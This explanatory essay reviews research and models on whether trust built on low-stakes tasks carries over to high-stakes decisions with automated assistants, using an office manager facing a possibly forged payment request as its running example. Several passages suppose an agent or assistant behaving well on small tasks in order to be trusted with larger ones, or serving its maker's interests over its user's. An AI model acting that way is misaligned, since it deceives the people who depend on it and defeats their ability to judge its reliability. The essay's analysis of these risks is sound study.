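# Building trust on low-stakes tasks before high-stakes decisions in human-machine teams

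## The idea and the distinctions it depends on

Researchers call a person and a machine that share work a human-machine team. People who work with automated systems, robots or AI assistants are often advised to give the machine minor jobs first, see how it does, and rely on it for serious ones later. Some organisations make this their policy and widen a machine's authority in steps. The advice assumes that good experience with minor jobs carries over to serious ones, including decisions that leave the person no time to check the machine's work.

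Suppose the office manager of a small import firm has used a software assistant for four months to sort her email, file invoices, book couriers and reorder packaging. It has done several hundred of these jobs with two or three trivial slips. Late on a Friday, a supplier writes that it has changed banks and will sell her goods to someone else unless 60,000 euros reaches the new account by five o'clock. The assistant compares the message with earlier correspondence, finds nothing wrong and offers to send the money. Nobody answers the supplier's phone. She will lose the shipment if the message is genuine and she waits, or the money if it is forged and she pays. She has twenty minutes to decide, and most of her evidence is the assistant's record on routine jobs.

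The claim that those months will make her readier to say yes breaks into four steps:

1. Success on small tasks raises her trust in the assistant.
2. The higher trust extends to tasks other than the ones she has seen it do.
3. It survives the rise in stakes.
4. It changes what she does.

Any of the four steps can fail while the others hold. Some theorists describe the first as a passage through stages and others as Bayesian updating, the revision of a probability as evidence comes in, but either way it can add little trust if the manager never doubted the assistant. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a review of research on military human-machine teams, describes findings that people tend to have high expectations of AI software from the outset, which leaves little room for their trust to grow. The second step fails if the invoices raise her trust in the assistant's filing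 but not in its judgment of letters. The third fails if she would have bet on Thursday that the assistant could spot a forgery but loses that confidence once 60,000 euros depend on it. The fourth fails if she still trusts the assistant but refuses to rely on it, perhaps because her employer forbids automated payments or because she would rather explain a lost shipment than a theft.

The chain describes what people do, not whether they are right to do it. All four steps could hold for someone who is about to wire money to a thief. Psychologists can learn whether trust carries over by asking people and watching them, but judging whether a good record on small tasks justifies trust on large ones requires examining the machine and the tasks.

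### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust* is a person's expectation that a machine will do a given task well or act as it should. *Reliance* is the behaviour of accepting the machine's output, letting it act, or declining to step in. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on trust from psychology, sociology and engineering, Lee and See (2004) argued for keeping the two separate. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, which is trust. That attitude leads to an intention to rely on the machine, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Other writers use "trust" to mean the intention or the behaviour. The *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* (2020), which accompany a survey of experimental methods, list eleven definitions in use. The most common, which defines trust as an attitude, appears in nine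 papers, about 11 percent of those surveyed. Only 30 percent of the papers use any of the eleven, so most presumably gave no definition.

The distinction matters in the last two steps of the chain. Lee and See list trust as only one of the influences on reliance, along with workload, self-confidence, the effort of switching the machine on, and perceived risk. An operator may trust a controller, intend to use it, and run out of time to engage it. Perceived risk matters most for the question of stakes. If it acts on the decision alongside trust, a larger possible loss can stop the manager from relying on the assistant without lowering her trust, and a researcher who only watches what she does will wrongly conclude that her trust has fallen.

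Trust matters most in an *unclear case*, a decision whose right answer the person cannot check in time. The person must then rely on trust instead of verification. Lee and See argue more generally that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. If the supplier had answered the phone, the manager could have checked, and her opinion of her assistant would hardly have mattered.

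An unclear case differs from one that the person could check but doesn't. Konaev and colleagues describe a flight-simulator experiment in which 25 pilots received a false automated warning of an engine fire while the other engine readings stayed normal. All 25 shut the engine down. The contrary evidence was on the instrument panel, so the pilots could have checked the warning, but they treated it as settled. The result measures reliance rather than trust, because a pilot who half doubted the alarm could also have shut the engine down for good reason, if ignoring a real fire seemed worse than shutting down a healthy engine.

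*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and the machine's actual reliability on the task in question. If the manager expects the assistant to file 99 invoices in 100 correctly, and it does, her trust is well calibrated for filing. Nobody knows whether it is calibrated for forged letters, because nobody has seen the assistant handle one. Lee and See use the term *functional specificity* for the degree to which a person's trust tracks the separate functions of a system. When functional specificity is low, the person's trust is closer to general trust, a single level for the whole machine. General trust makes the second step of the chain easy, but it also lets confidence spread to functions that haven't been shown to be reliable.

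*Overtrust* is expecting more of a machine than it can do, and *undertrust* is expecting less. (Lee and See call the shortfall distrust, but the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites evidence that distrust is a separate attitude, related to trust but not just a low level of it, so "undertrust" is the safer term.) Overtrust leads people to leave a failing machine alone. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust deprives people of the benefit of a machine that works, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers. It also tends to perpetuate itself, because people do not use a system they distrust, so they see little of what it can do and have no occasion to trust it more. This is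 probably the best argument for starting with low-stakes tasks, since a small trial lets sceptics see what the system can do.

Low-stakes trials can also lead to overtrust. On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot missile-defence system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired a few seconds later and killed the pilot. Konaev and colleagues report that investigators partly blamed the operators' uncritical trust in the automation. Training and exercises, where mistakes were harmless, had reinforced that trust but had given the operators too little practice in telling friendly aircraft from hostile missiles, the kind of case that later mattered. We can't tell from the incident how much of the overtrust came from training, since Konaev and colleagues also cite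 the operators' youth, the culture of Army air defence and the stress of an expected chemical attack.

Good calibration does not guarantee good decisions either. The National Academies committee points to conflicting results on this, and to an explanation for some of them, which is that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine do well and badly on the same cases. If the forged letter that fools the assistant would also fool the manager, knowing the assistant's exact error rate does not help her much, because her own judgement is no better.

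### What makes a task minor

Paying 60,000 euros into a new account differs from filing an invoice in at least four ways, and the usual advice is unclear about which of them matters.

*Stakes* are how much is lost if the machine gets the task wrong. For example, an invoice for 40 euros and one for 4,000 euros differ only in stakes if they have the same supplier and layout and the manager has the same chance to check them. *Difficulty* is how likely the person thinks the machine is to fail, regardless of how much would be lost. A cleanly typed invoice and a smudged handwritten one, both for 40 euros, could differ in difficulty.

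The *kind of task* can change while the stakes and difficulty stay the same. Copying figures from an invoice and translating a line of a supplier's letter are different jobs, but they could have the same error rate and the same cost per error, and the manager could find both equally easy to check. Real pairs of tasks rarely match this closely. A new kind of task usually has a new and unknown difficulty, which is one reason why results on trust transfer (a change in trust on one task caused by experience of the machine on another) can be hard to interpret.

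Lastly, tasks differ in whether the person can *check or undo the result*. A manager can check a 400-euro payment to a new account on a Monday morning, when the supplier answers the phone, but not on a Friday evening, when nobody does. An uncaught error would do the same damage at either time. The ability to undo a payment is harder to separate from the stakes, because less is at risk if the bank can recall the money. The two stay separate only if stakes are measured as the loss that would follow if the mistake were not reversed.

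The difference between stakes and difficulty causes the most trouble in reading experiments, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that entering an invoice herself takes the manager five euros' worth of time and that she never makes a mistake. The assistant misreads one typed invoice in 100, and a misreading costs 40 euros, so handing the job over costs her 40 cents on average. She hands it over. Now change one thing at a time:

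| | Chance of error | Loss per error | Average cost of relying | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed invoice, small sum | 1 in 100 | 40 euros | 0.40 euros | Relies |
| Higher stakes only | 1 in 100 | 4,000 euros | 40 euros | Does it herself |
| Higher difficulty only | 1 in 4 | 40 euros | 10 euros | Does it herself |

She takes the job back in both altered cases, so an observer who sees only that cannot tell them apart. Her trust should differ, though, because she ought to expect more errors only if the invoices become harder to read. If just the sum grows, a sensible person would report the same trust as before while relying less.

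If people's trust falls when a study moves them from easy tasks to hard ones, the result is roughly what good calibration would produce, and the study has not tested stakes. Adding danger to the scene does not automatically fix the design. When a driving simulator goes from an empty road to a crowded street, a crash becomes more likely as well as more harmful. People may also confuse stakes with difficulty and assume that a high-stakes task must be a hard one. An experimenter can detect this only by raising the stakes while keeping the difficulty constant, and by asking people about their trust as well as observing their reliance.

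The same distinction affects whether a good record justifies trust. If a machine has entered several hundred small sums correctly, that is decent evidence that it will enter large ones correctly, provided the tasks are otherwise alike and the machine works the same way whatever the amount. A similar record on typed invoices is poor evidence about handwritten ones, which are harder to read. The advice to start small is therefore much sounder for tasks that are minor because mistakes do little harm than for tasks that are minor because they are easy, and ordinary work mixes the two kinds.

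### Where the research began and how it measures trust

Research on trust in machines grew out of industrial control rooms, where automation had turned operators into supervisors who watched a process and chose when to take over. In the 1970s Sheridan suggested that trust might shape how people relate to automation, as it shapes how they relate to each other. Muir took up the idea in a 1989 thesis at the University of Toronto, and Lee and Moray ran a 1992 experiment on a simulated milk-pasteurisation plant in which participants could run the equipment by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, also used a simulated plant and found that operators used the automation they trusted, took over by hand from the automation they distrusted, and monitored less where they trusted more.

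Muir's questionnaire from this period is short, and researchers still use it with AI systems. Respondents give a rating from 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely) on four points, as the *Supplementary Materials* reproduce them:

- how far they can predict what the system will do from one moment to the next;
- how far they can count on it to do its job;
- how much faith they have that it will cope with whatever conditions arise in future;
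- how much they trust it overall.

The item on faith comes closest to the manager's problem because it concerns situations the respondent has not yet seen, but no item covers the consequences of a failure. The items also refer to "the system" as a whole, so the answers describe general trust unless the researcher asks about each component or task separately.

The early findings are less secure than their standing in the field might suggest. Muir and Moray reported that, with a few exceptions, operators' trust changed very little with experience, which casts doubt on the first step of the chain. Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 students. This time trust grew with use, and it recovered from a fault once the machine had run without errors for a while. Contrary to the original result, Lee also found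 that the item on counting on the system was generally the best predictor of overall trust. Lee's sample is too small to settle which study is right. FORRT's public catalogue of replications lists one attempt, from 2021, under *Trust in automation. Part II* and records it as failed.

Other researchers use longer scales or avoid questionnaires. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, sort the methods into self-report, behaviour (how often people follow advice, delegate a decision or check the machine's work) and physiology, such as skin conductance or brain activity. They object that questionnaires measure trust at one moment and miss how it changes. That is a serious limitation when the question is how trust changes from one task to the next. Behavioural measures can follow a person continuously, but they record reliance rather than trust. When a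 paper reports higher trust, it may therefore mean a higher rating on a scale, fewer checks or more accepted suggestions. A manager who paid the 60,000 euros only because nobody answered the phone would count as trusting on the last two.

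## Theories of how experience on small tasks becomes trust

Three of the four items on Muir's questionnaire, those on predicting a system, counting on it and having faith in it, come from a theory about couples. The psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed it in *Trust in close relationships* (1985). They divided trust into three parts and expected the parts to develop in order as a relationship matured:

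- *Predictability* concerns what the partner does. Someone whose partner has come home by six every evening expects the same tonight.
- *Dependability* concerns what the partner is like. After enough kept promises, a person stops counting them and starts to think of the partner as reliable.
- *Faith* concerns the partner's motives. It covers situations the couple has never faced, such as a serious illness.

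A survey of established couples supported the division into three parts. It is much weaker evidence for their order, because people in established relationships have mostly passed through any stages that exist. Forty years later, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel calls the study "seriously under-powered" and notes that research on how trust develops is still scarce. In a later study, he and Miller followed couples for two years and found that changes in trust depended less on how partners had behaved in conflicts than on the motives people read into that behaviour. The same record can therefore build one person's trust without affecting another's. An office manager who thinks any software can file invoices will learn little about her assistant from watching it file them.

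Muir applied the three parts to machines in 1994. As Lee summarises her version, predictability is how consistently a machine acts in a given situation, and dependability is how far an operator can count on the machine as a whole. Faith is the expectation that it will perform in future situations that its past behaviour does not cover. The manager might first notice that the assistant always puts a supplier's invoices in the right folder, then come to see it as careful, and finally believe that it would handle a suspicious letter well.

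Only faith could lead her to trust the machine with the letter about the new bank account, because predictability depends on close precedents, which an unclear case usually lacks. Rempel and his co-authors wrote that faith lets people "go beyond the available evidence". Their theory explains how someone might come to feel secure about a decision, but she could feel equally secure about a machine that was about to fail.

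The theory's order of stages is also in doubt. Muir expected predictability to matter first and faith last, but when she and Moray tested this on their simulated plant, faith was the best predictor of operators' overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. Besides the replication that favoured dependability, Lee ran two more experiments, one in a driving simulator and one with engineering students at the rebuilt plant. In both, dependability was the best predictor from the start. All these studies inferred the stages from which questionnaire item best predicted overall trust at each point, but an operator could have plenty of faith in a machine without faith being the best predictor. Still, if faith does come early, people don't need a run of small successes to acquire it, and the small tasks would serve mainly to correct it.

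The stage account is also difficult to cite in favour of harmless first tasks. In Lee's summary, people come to see a partner as dependable through experiences that involve risk and vulnerability, and filing an invoice involves almost none. The account therefore favours first tasks with small but real stakes.

### What a minor task can reveal

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An integrative model of organizational trust* (1995) focuses instead on what people judge when they decide whether to trust someone. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party (quoted in Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, 2023). The last condition fits an unclear case well, although "willingness" is closer to an intention to rely than to an expectation.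 The model traces this willingness to judgements of the other party's *ability* (competence in the relevant domain), *benevolence* (goodwill towards the person doing the trusting) and *integrity* (adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable).

Small tasks mainly reveal ability, and only at tasks of the same kind. They reveal much less about benevolence, because most involve no conflict of interest. Suppose the assistant books the cheapest courier. If that courier also pays a commission to the software's maker, the manager learns nothing about whose side the assistant is on. If a more expensive courier pays the commission, she has some evidence that the assistant is on hers. The National Academies committee describes a similar situation in teams as a *strain test*, in which one member helps another to its own disadvantage, and reports that passing such tests strengthens trust.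 Likewise, keeping a rule is evidence of integrity only when breaking it would have been tempting. Even then, an agent may behave well on small tasks in order to be trusted with larger ones.

Muir thought that something like benevolence and integrity applied to machines. Alongside technical competence, she considered *fiduciary responsibility*, the sociologist Barber's term for the duty to put another's interests before one's own. In the experiment with Moray, competence captured what operators meant by trust better than responsibility did. This is unsurprising for a milk pump, since operators had no reason to suspect that it served someone else's interests. The finding may not hold for software that chooses between sellers or selects which messages its user sees.

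Muir's basic formula for trust adds the expectations together, but Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that multiplying them may be more accurate. Suppose the manager scores the assistant 0.9 for competence after months of clean filing, but 0.5 for responsibility because she knows nothing about its motives. Averaging the scores gives 0.7, and multiplying them gives 0.45. A long record of competent work can make up for her ignorance if trust behaves like an average, but if it behaves like a product, trust can't rise above 0.5 until she learns more about the assistant's motives.

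Hoff and Bashir (2015) sort trust by its source. *Dispositional* trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, *situational* trust varies with conditions such as workload and perceived risk, and *learned* trust comes from knowledge and experience of the system. Small tasks mainly affect learned trust, whereas raising the stakes also changes the situation.

### Trust as one number and trust as a function

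These theories leave open how far a success on one task should raise trust in another. Mathematical models have to take a position on it, and the older ones treat trust as a single number for the whole machine. Lee and Moray fitted such a model to ratings that operators of a simulated plant gave after each of 60 trials over three days. Trust in each trial depended on trust in the trial before, the system's performance and faults in both trials, and random noise. Gao and Lee later used a simpler equation, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also set out. Without its noise term, it is:

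T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n)

T(n) is trust after the nth experience, B(n) is the person's latest belief about what the machine can do, and s is the weight of new information against old. If a success sets B to 1, a failure sets it to 0, and s is 0.1, someone whose trust starts at 0.5 reaches 0.83 after ten successes. One failure then lowers it to 0.74, about where it was after six successes. The tenth success raised trust by 0.02, while the failure lowered it by 0.08. A success adds s × (1 − T) and a failure removes s × T, so a failure changes trust more than a success does whenever trust is above 0.5. Rempel similarly explains that trust between partners is easier to break than to build because high trust can fall much further than it can rise.

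The equation has no term for the task, so if ten invoices raise the manager's trust to 0.83, it is 0.83 for every task, including those with forged letters. Single-number models also cannot easily account for a finding by Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues that operators lose more trust when automation fails at an easy task than at a hard one.

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, replace the number with a function that gives a separate level of trust, between 0 and 1, for every possible task. They developed it to account for ratings that people gave before and after watching a household robot or a simulated self-driving car. In the model, each task is a point in a space, and similar tasks lie close together. The person has a hidden estimate of how capable the machine is at each point, along with some uncertainty about it. The starting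 beliefs form a *Gaussian process*, which means that the scores for any set of tasks follow a joint normal distribution. Learning about one score therefore changes the estimates of the others, and a *kernel*, a formula for similarity, controls by how much:

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′))

The letters x and x′ stand for the positions of the two tasks. M is a matrix, which the researchers fit to people's ratings, that gives more weight to the differences people care about. The kernel equals 1 for identical tasks and falls towards 0 as they move apart. After each success or failure, the model revises the estimates by Bayes' rule (in practice by a close approximation to it). If the first observation is on task x₁, the estimate for any other task x shifts by

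γ × k(x, x₁)

where γ is positive after a success and negative after a failure. A task half as similar gets half the shift. To turn an estimate into trust, the model scales it down according to how much uncertainty remains and then converts it to a probability.

Suppose the manager's trust in the assistant starts at 0.5 for every task, and she sees it enter one typed invoice correctly. With the model's noise and initial uncertainty both set to 1, her trust for another typed invoice rises to 0.67. If handwritten invoices have a similarity of 0.82 to typed ones, her trust for those rises to 0.63. If judging a letter has a similarity of 0.05, her trust for that task rises only to 0.51. The similarities are invented, but they illustrate the model's prediction that trust rises more for tasks more similar to the one she saw.

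The best version of Soh and colleagues' model predicted people's trust ratings somewhat better than a model that represented trust as a single number. On tasks left out of the fitting, its average error was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The single-number model's was 0.20 in the household setting and 0.22 in the driving one. The best version used a small neural network to correct its Bayesian updates, and the correction was sometimes large even when Bayes' rule called for almost no change. Bayes' rule apparently describes only part of how people revise their trust.

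The similarity kernel is symmetric, so on its own it predicts that a success on an easy task raises trust in a hard one as much as the reverse. The ratings did not follow that pattern, and Soh and colleagues had to add a starting opinion about which tasks are hard. They tried lowering the initial estimate for hard tasks, but starting the model with imaginary past successes and failures worked better. This starting opinion matters for the advice to start small, because a person who initially doubts that the machine can do the major task needs more evidence from minor ones.

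The model measures the similarity between tasks using word vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of the words in a task's description. After a robot had steered around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the model predicted sensible trust levels of 0.86 for going to the table and 0.61 for picking up a banana, but it also predicted 0.83 for navigating to the moon. People's mistakes about similarity are presumably less extreme, but their trust can also be misplaced, because the kernel describes which tasks seem alike to a person, and those tasks may differ in what makes the machine fail.

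Two of the model's assumptions matter for high-stakes cases. First, Soh and colleagues assume that robots do not deliberately deceive, so their function covers ability but not benevolence or integrity. They acknowledge that trust is arguably most crucial in new and uncertain situations, where the robot's intentions can matter as well as its capability. Second, their task descriptions leave out the consequences of failure, although the model could include them. If stakes were part of a task's position, a 40-euro invoice and a 4,000-euro invoice would lie some distance apart, and trust earned on one would only partly transfer to the other. If stakes are left out, trust is the same for both invoices, and the larger sum can only affect how much trust a person needs before relying on the machine.

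### How much trust a decision needs

Suppose that a machine succeeds with probability p. Let G be the gain if it succeeds and L the loss if it fails, both compared with doing the task oneself. Relying on it pays on average when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

which rearranges to

p > L / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*. For the manager's typed invoices, counting the five euros of time saved, it is 35/40, or 0.875, if a misreading costs 40 euros, and 3,995/4,000, or just under 0.999, if it costs 4,000. Her expectation of 0.99 is above the first figure but below the second. Higher stakes raise the break-even probability but don't change p, which depends on the difficulty of the task.

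The formula assumes that she would do the task perfectly herself. If her own attempt would instead succeed with probability q and carry the same gain and loss, she should hand the task over whenever p is greater than q, however high the stakes. High stakes are therefore a reason to avoid the machine only when the person has a safer alternative. Gao and Lee's model compares the machine and the person in the same way, since it treats the preference for automation as trust minus self-confidence.

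In the Friday decision, the manager can keep the money. Suppose the shipment would earn her firm 20,000 euros. Compared with keeping the money, paying gains 20,000 euros (G) if the letter is genuine and loses 60,000 euros (L) if it is forged. The break-even probability is therefore 60,000/80,000, or 0.75. She should pay only if the assistant's verdict that the letter is genuine has more than a 75 percent chance of being right.

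Suppose a new employee in her place has watched the assistant do only ten minor jobs, all correctly. Statisticians often describe beliefs about an unknown success rate with a *Beta distribution*. If the new employee starts with Beta(5,5), she reasons as if she had already seen five successes and five failures, so she expects a success rate of 0.5. The ten successes bring her count to 15 successes in 20 trials, which raises her expected success rate for minor jobs to 0.75.

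Judging a letter is a different task, but suppose it is similar enough to the minor jobs for three of the ten successes to count. This discount is an assumption of the example and does not follow from probability theory. Her count for letters is then eight successes in 13 trials, which gives an expectation of 0.62. This is below the bar of 0.75, so relying on the assistant is not yet justified. Even at full weight, the ten successes would only have brought her level with the bar. At three in ten, she would need 34 successful minor jobs in total to pass it.

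Under the discount model, enough successes on small tasks can always build the trust needed for larger ones. The manager has seen hundreds of jobs go well, and at the same discount 300 successes would count as 90 and lift her expectation for letters to 0.95. In the Gaussian process model, there is a limit to how much trust invoices can build. Suppose someone starts at 0.5 for both tasks and then learns for certain that the assistant handles 99 invoices in 100 correctly. If the kernel sets the similarity between invoices and letters at 0.3, with noise and initial uncertainty again set to 1, her trust for letters rises only to 0.69. More invoices cannot raise it further, because she already knows how well the assistant handles them and is still uncertain how well skill at invoices predicts skill at letters.

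So the two ways of discounting differ on whether a long record on minor tasks can ever justify relying on a machine for a major one. The Gaussian process seems more accurate in the manager's case, because her assistant could file invoices perfectly for ten years without ever having to recognise a forgery.

### Rare and severe failures

A flawless record is limited evidence even when the minor and major tasks are the same. If a machine fails at a rate r and each trial is independent of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − r) to the power n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for r gives roughly 3/n, the usual 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after a flawless run. After 300 flawless trials, a failure rate as high as 1 in 100 is still compatible with the record.

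That is good enough for many jobs, but not when a failure would do 1,000 times as much harm as a success does good. The break-even probability of success is then 1,000/1,001, so the machine must fail less than about once in 1,000 attempts. Bringing the bound of 3/n down to that level takes about 3,000 relevant trials without a failure.

The figure depends partly on how cautious the person wants to be. Someone who only needs relying on the machine to be worthwhile on average, and who starts with no opinion about the failure rate (every value equally likely), could stop after about 1,000 flawless trials. Starting from the new employee's Beta(5,5) prior, the same person would need almost 5,000. The manager has seen only a few hundred jobs, far fewer than any of these figures, and very few of those jobs were relevant. A small firm that receives five letters a year about changed bank details would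 take 600 years to see 3,000 of them.

The calculation also assumes that the machine and its task stay the same. A software update can suddenly change the failure rate. The National Academies committee warns of *concept drift*, in which an AI system faces situations unlike those it was trained on. Fraud is a worse problem, because forgers make their letters look like ones that have passed before.

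However, the evidence can come from decisions with no money at risk. If the assistant works the same way whatever the sum, its maker could give it thousands of genuine and forged letters with no payment attached and count its mistakes. These would be low-stakes trials of the hard task itself, and the manager would learn far more from 3,000 of them than from another 3,000 invoices, provided that the test forgeries were as good as real ones.

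## Starting small between people: models, experiments and the problem of motive

The calculations so far assume that the assistant's chance of success depends on its skill and the task. A person's chance of success can also depend on what they could gain by lying now and how much more they might gain by lying later. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly among advisers, borrowers and business partners.

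Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and whose reliability can be judged only by his actions. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Because credibility is valuable, long-term arrangements can survive without a binding contract. But an adviser can also exploit that credibility, and Sobel describes the situations in which the adviser benefits from doing so.

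### A small deal followed by a large one

A two-round example, simpler than Sobel's models, shows the mechanism. Suppose the office manager wants to buy goods in a country she does not know, and hires a local adviser who can tell which of many suppliers will deliver. The first deal has a stake of 1,000 euros and the second 10,000. In each, she gains the stake if her chosen supplier delivers and loses it otherwise. She can also stay out of a deal and neither gain nor lose.

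A friendly adviser always names a good supplier. A hostile one secretly works for a rival who gains whatever she loses and loses whatever she gains. She learns after each deal whether the advice was good, and after one piece of bad advice she never listens to him again. The hostile adviser's totals, in thousands of euros, are:

| Order of stakes | Lies in round one | Honest in round one, lies in round two |
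|---|---|---|
| 1, then 10 | 1 + 0 = 1 | −1 + 10 = 9 |
| 10, then 1 | 10 + 0 = 10 | −10 + 1 = −9 |

If the small deal comes first, a hostile adviser gives good advice, because a lie would win him 1 and forfeit the chance of 10. A friendly adviser would give the same advice, so the manager learns nothing about which kind she has hired. If she thought beforehand that there was a 60 percent chance he was friendly, she should still think so. The possible gain and loss are equal, so she breaks even at 50 percent. She therefore relies on him for the large deal, and loses 10,000 euros if he is hostile.

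If the large deal comes first, a hostile adviser lies at once, so good advice proves that the adviser is friendly. But she learns this too late for it to be worth much. At 60 percent, she can expect to make 2,600 euros overall by starting large and 3,000 by starting small. Early conduct reveals motive only when a bad partner has more to gain by misbehaving now than by waiting, and testing a partner then risks a large loss.

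If she starts out more suspicious, she does learn something from the small deal. Suppose she thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that the adviser is friendly. If a hostile adviser were always honest at first, her estimate would stay at 30 percent and she would refuse the large deal, so he would gain nothing from his honesty. If he always lied at first, good advice would convince her that he was friendly, so he would gain by giving it. In the only stable outcome, he is honest three times in seven. Good advice then correctly raises her estimate from 30 percent to exactly 50 percent, the break-even point, where she is indifferent about the large deal and on average makes nothing from it. She takes it one time in five, which makes a hostile adviser indifferent between lying and being honest at first.

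Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), in *Intelligence Breakthroughs*, a working paper on espionage, find a similar pattern over an unlimited number of rounds. A target does not know whether a spy can read its messages. A spy who can read them may act on what he learns, which exposes him, or may pretend to know nothing. Each quiet round makes the target a little less suspicious and a little more candid, which makes acting on the messages more tempting. Once suspicion falls below a certain level, the target writes with complete honesty and a spy who can read the messages is certain to act on them. A long quiet spell is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the spy cannot read the messages, and a spy who can will act on them at the latest when the target has stopped being careful.

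### When rising stakes expose a bad partner

The first deal fails as a test because the second is ten times larger. Suppose there are five deals instead, with stakes of 1,000, 1,900, 3,600, 6,800 and 10,000 euros. A hostile adviser who lies on the first deal makes 1,000 euros. If he helps once and lies on the second, he makes 900. If he helps on the first four and lies on the last, he gives up 13,300 euros to gain 10,000, a net loss of 3,300. He does best by lying immediately, when it costs the manager only 1,000 euros. Even if she gives him a 30 percent chance of being friendly, the schedule is worth trying. She can expect to lose 400 euros on the first deal but make 3,000 on the last, which was worth nothing to her in the two-deal version.

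Joel Watson most fully developed the main reply to the pessimistic reading of Sobel. His *Starting Small and Commitment* (1999) models a long partnership in which both sides are unsure of each other. The partners jointly set the stakes, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. In the most efficient equilibria, the stakes generally start small and grow, good and bad partners separate quickly, and two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at the start. A research-grant summary on Grantome explains that low early stakes may induce a partner with no interest in lasting cooperation to cheat while cheating does little harm. Its example is arms-reduction treaties, which countries usually negotiate in phases because a single huge agreement would be disastrous for a side that kept to it while the other cheated.

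The reply depends on several conditions, and the example makes it possible to say how demanding they are. Let s be the present stake, s′ the next one, and δ the weight the hostile adviser gives to the next round compared with this one (1 if he is perfectly patient, less if he is impatient or the relationship may end). Lying now brings him s. Helping now and lying next time brings him −s + δs′. He therefore lies now if

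s′ / s < 2 / δ

If he is perfectly patient, each stake must be less than double the one before.

The 2 appears because he loses as much by helping honestly as he would gain by lying. If he loses nothing by helping honestly, the condition tightens to s′/s < 1/δ. For an adviser with a δ of 0.9, the stakes can then grow by at most 11 percent a round, and it takes 22 increases to get from 1 to 10. If he is also perfectly patient, no increase is small enough, and he will always wait for the largest deal on offer. Raising the stakes gradually therefore screens out partners who are impatient or who lose a lot by behaving well.

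The manager must also keep to her schedule, which is hard. After good advice on the first of the five deals, she is sure that the adviser is friendly, so she has reason to skip the next three and go straight to 10. A hostile adviser who expects this will be honest on the first deal, since −1 + 10 is better than 1, and the test stops working. Watson's results also depend on what the partners can renegotiate. Separation is quick in the commitment paper, whereas *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) uses a strong condition on renegotiation to select one equilibrium, in which the partners start small.

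Finally, she has to find out when the advice was bad. An adviser who can steal a little from every small deal without her noticing has no reason to stop, and she may count each of those deals as a success.

Rising stakes can also keep a bad partner in line without exposing the bad motive. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models an informed adviser who reports to a decision maker with a possible hidden bias. The model could describe an employer who consults a junior on increasingly important matters, with the employer's motives in doubt rather than the junior's. If the possible bias is large and her reputation is poor enough, the stakes rise at a rate that makes a biased employer indifferent between behaving well and giving in to her bias. The adviser does not want her to reveal herself at the start, because that would end their communication, and he prefers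 to communicate even with a biased employer. The larger the possible conflict of interest, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow.

So a schedule that steadily rewards good behaviour can produce a long good record in someone who still intends to exploit the other side's trust later. The other side benefits from the good behaviour while it lasts, but the record is poor evidence of how that person will act in the next and largest decision.

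### What people do when they can start small

Economists have tested these ideas by giving people money to risk on each other. They usually call handing over the money "trust", but in the terms used here it is reliance. The experiments directly vary the size and order of the stakes, but most of the partners are people, so the results are less direct evidence about machines.

Kurzban, Rigdon and Wilson (2008), in *Incremental approaches to establishing trust*, compared an investment game in which the amounts could only increase with a one-shot game, one in which they could only decrease, and one with no restriction. The results were mixed. Repeated play generally produced more cooperation than a single round, and people who had the choice seemed to prefer building up gradually, but this preference does not show that building up gradually works better than other forms of repetition.

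The most informative of these experiments for the problem of motive is by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, who ran it with 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. A sender chose how much to trust a receiver, who then either repaid the trust or kept the money. Each pair continued to another round with a probability of 75 percent, so a match lasted four rounds on average, after which everyone changed partners. In each session, one of the eight receivers was a computer that always repaid, and the students knew it. The payoffs in the baseline version were:

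| Sender's choice | Receiver repays (sender, receiver) | Receiver defaults (sender, receiver) |
|---|---|---|
| No trust | 24, 15 (no choice to make) | – |
| Low trust | 32, 22 | 20, 42 |
| Medium trust | 44, 36 | 12, 72 |
| High trust | 56, 42 | 0, 80 |

The researchers made receivers impatient by cutting their payoffs by a third each round. Combined with the chance that the match would end, this made each round worth half as much to them as the one before. A receiver who cares only about money and expects no trust after a default would make a total of 57 by defaulting on low trust, counting later rounds at their reduced value. He would make 65.5 by repaying and then defaulting on medium trust in the next round, so he repays. When he receives medium trust, he would make 87 by defaulting and 83.5 by repaying and then defaulting on high trust, so he defaults. Both trustworthy and selfish receivers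 might therefore repay low trust, but their responses to medium trust distinguish them.

The result depends heavily on how impatient he is. If each later round had counted for three quarters as much as the one before, repaying medium trust to reach high trust would have been worth about 130 to him, against 117 for defaulting. The test at medium stakes would then have failed to reveal his motives, and the sender would have discovered them only at high stakes, with the most to lose.

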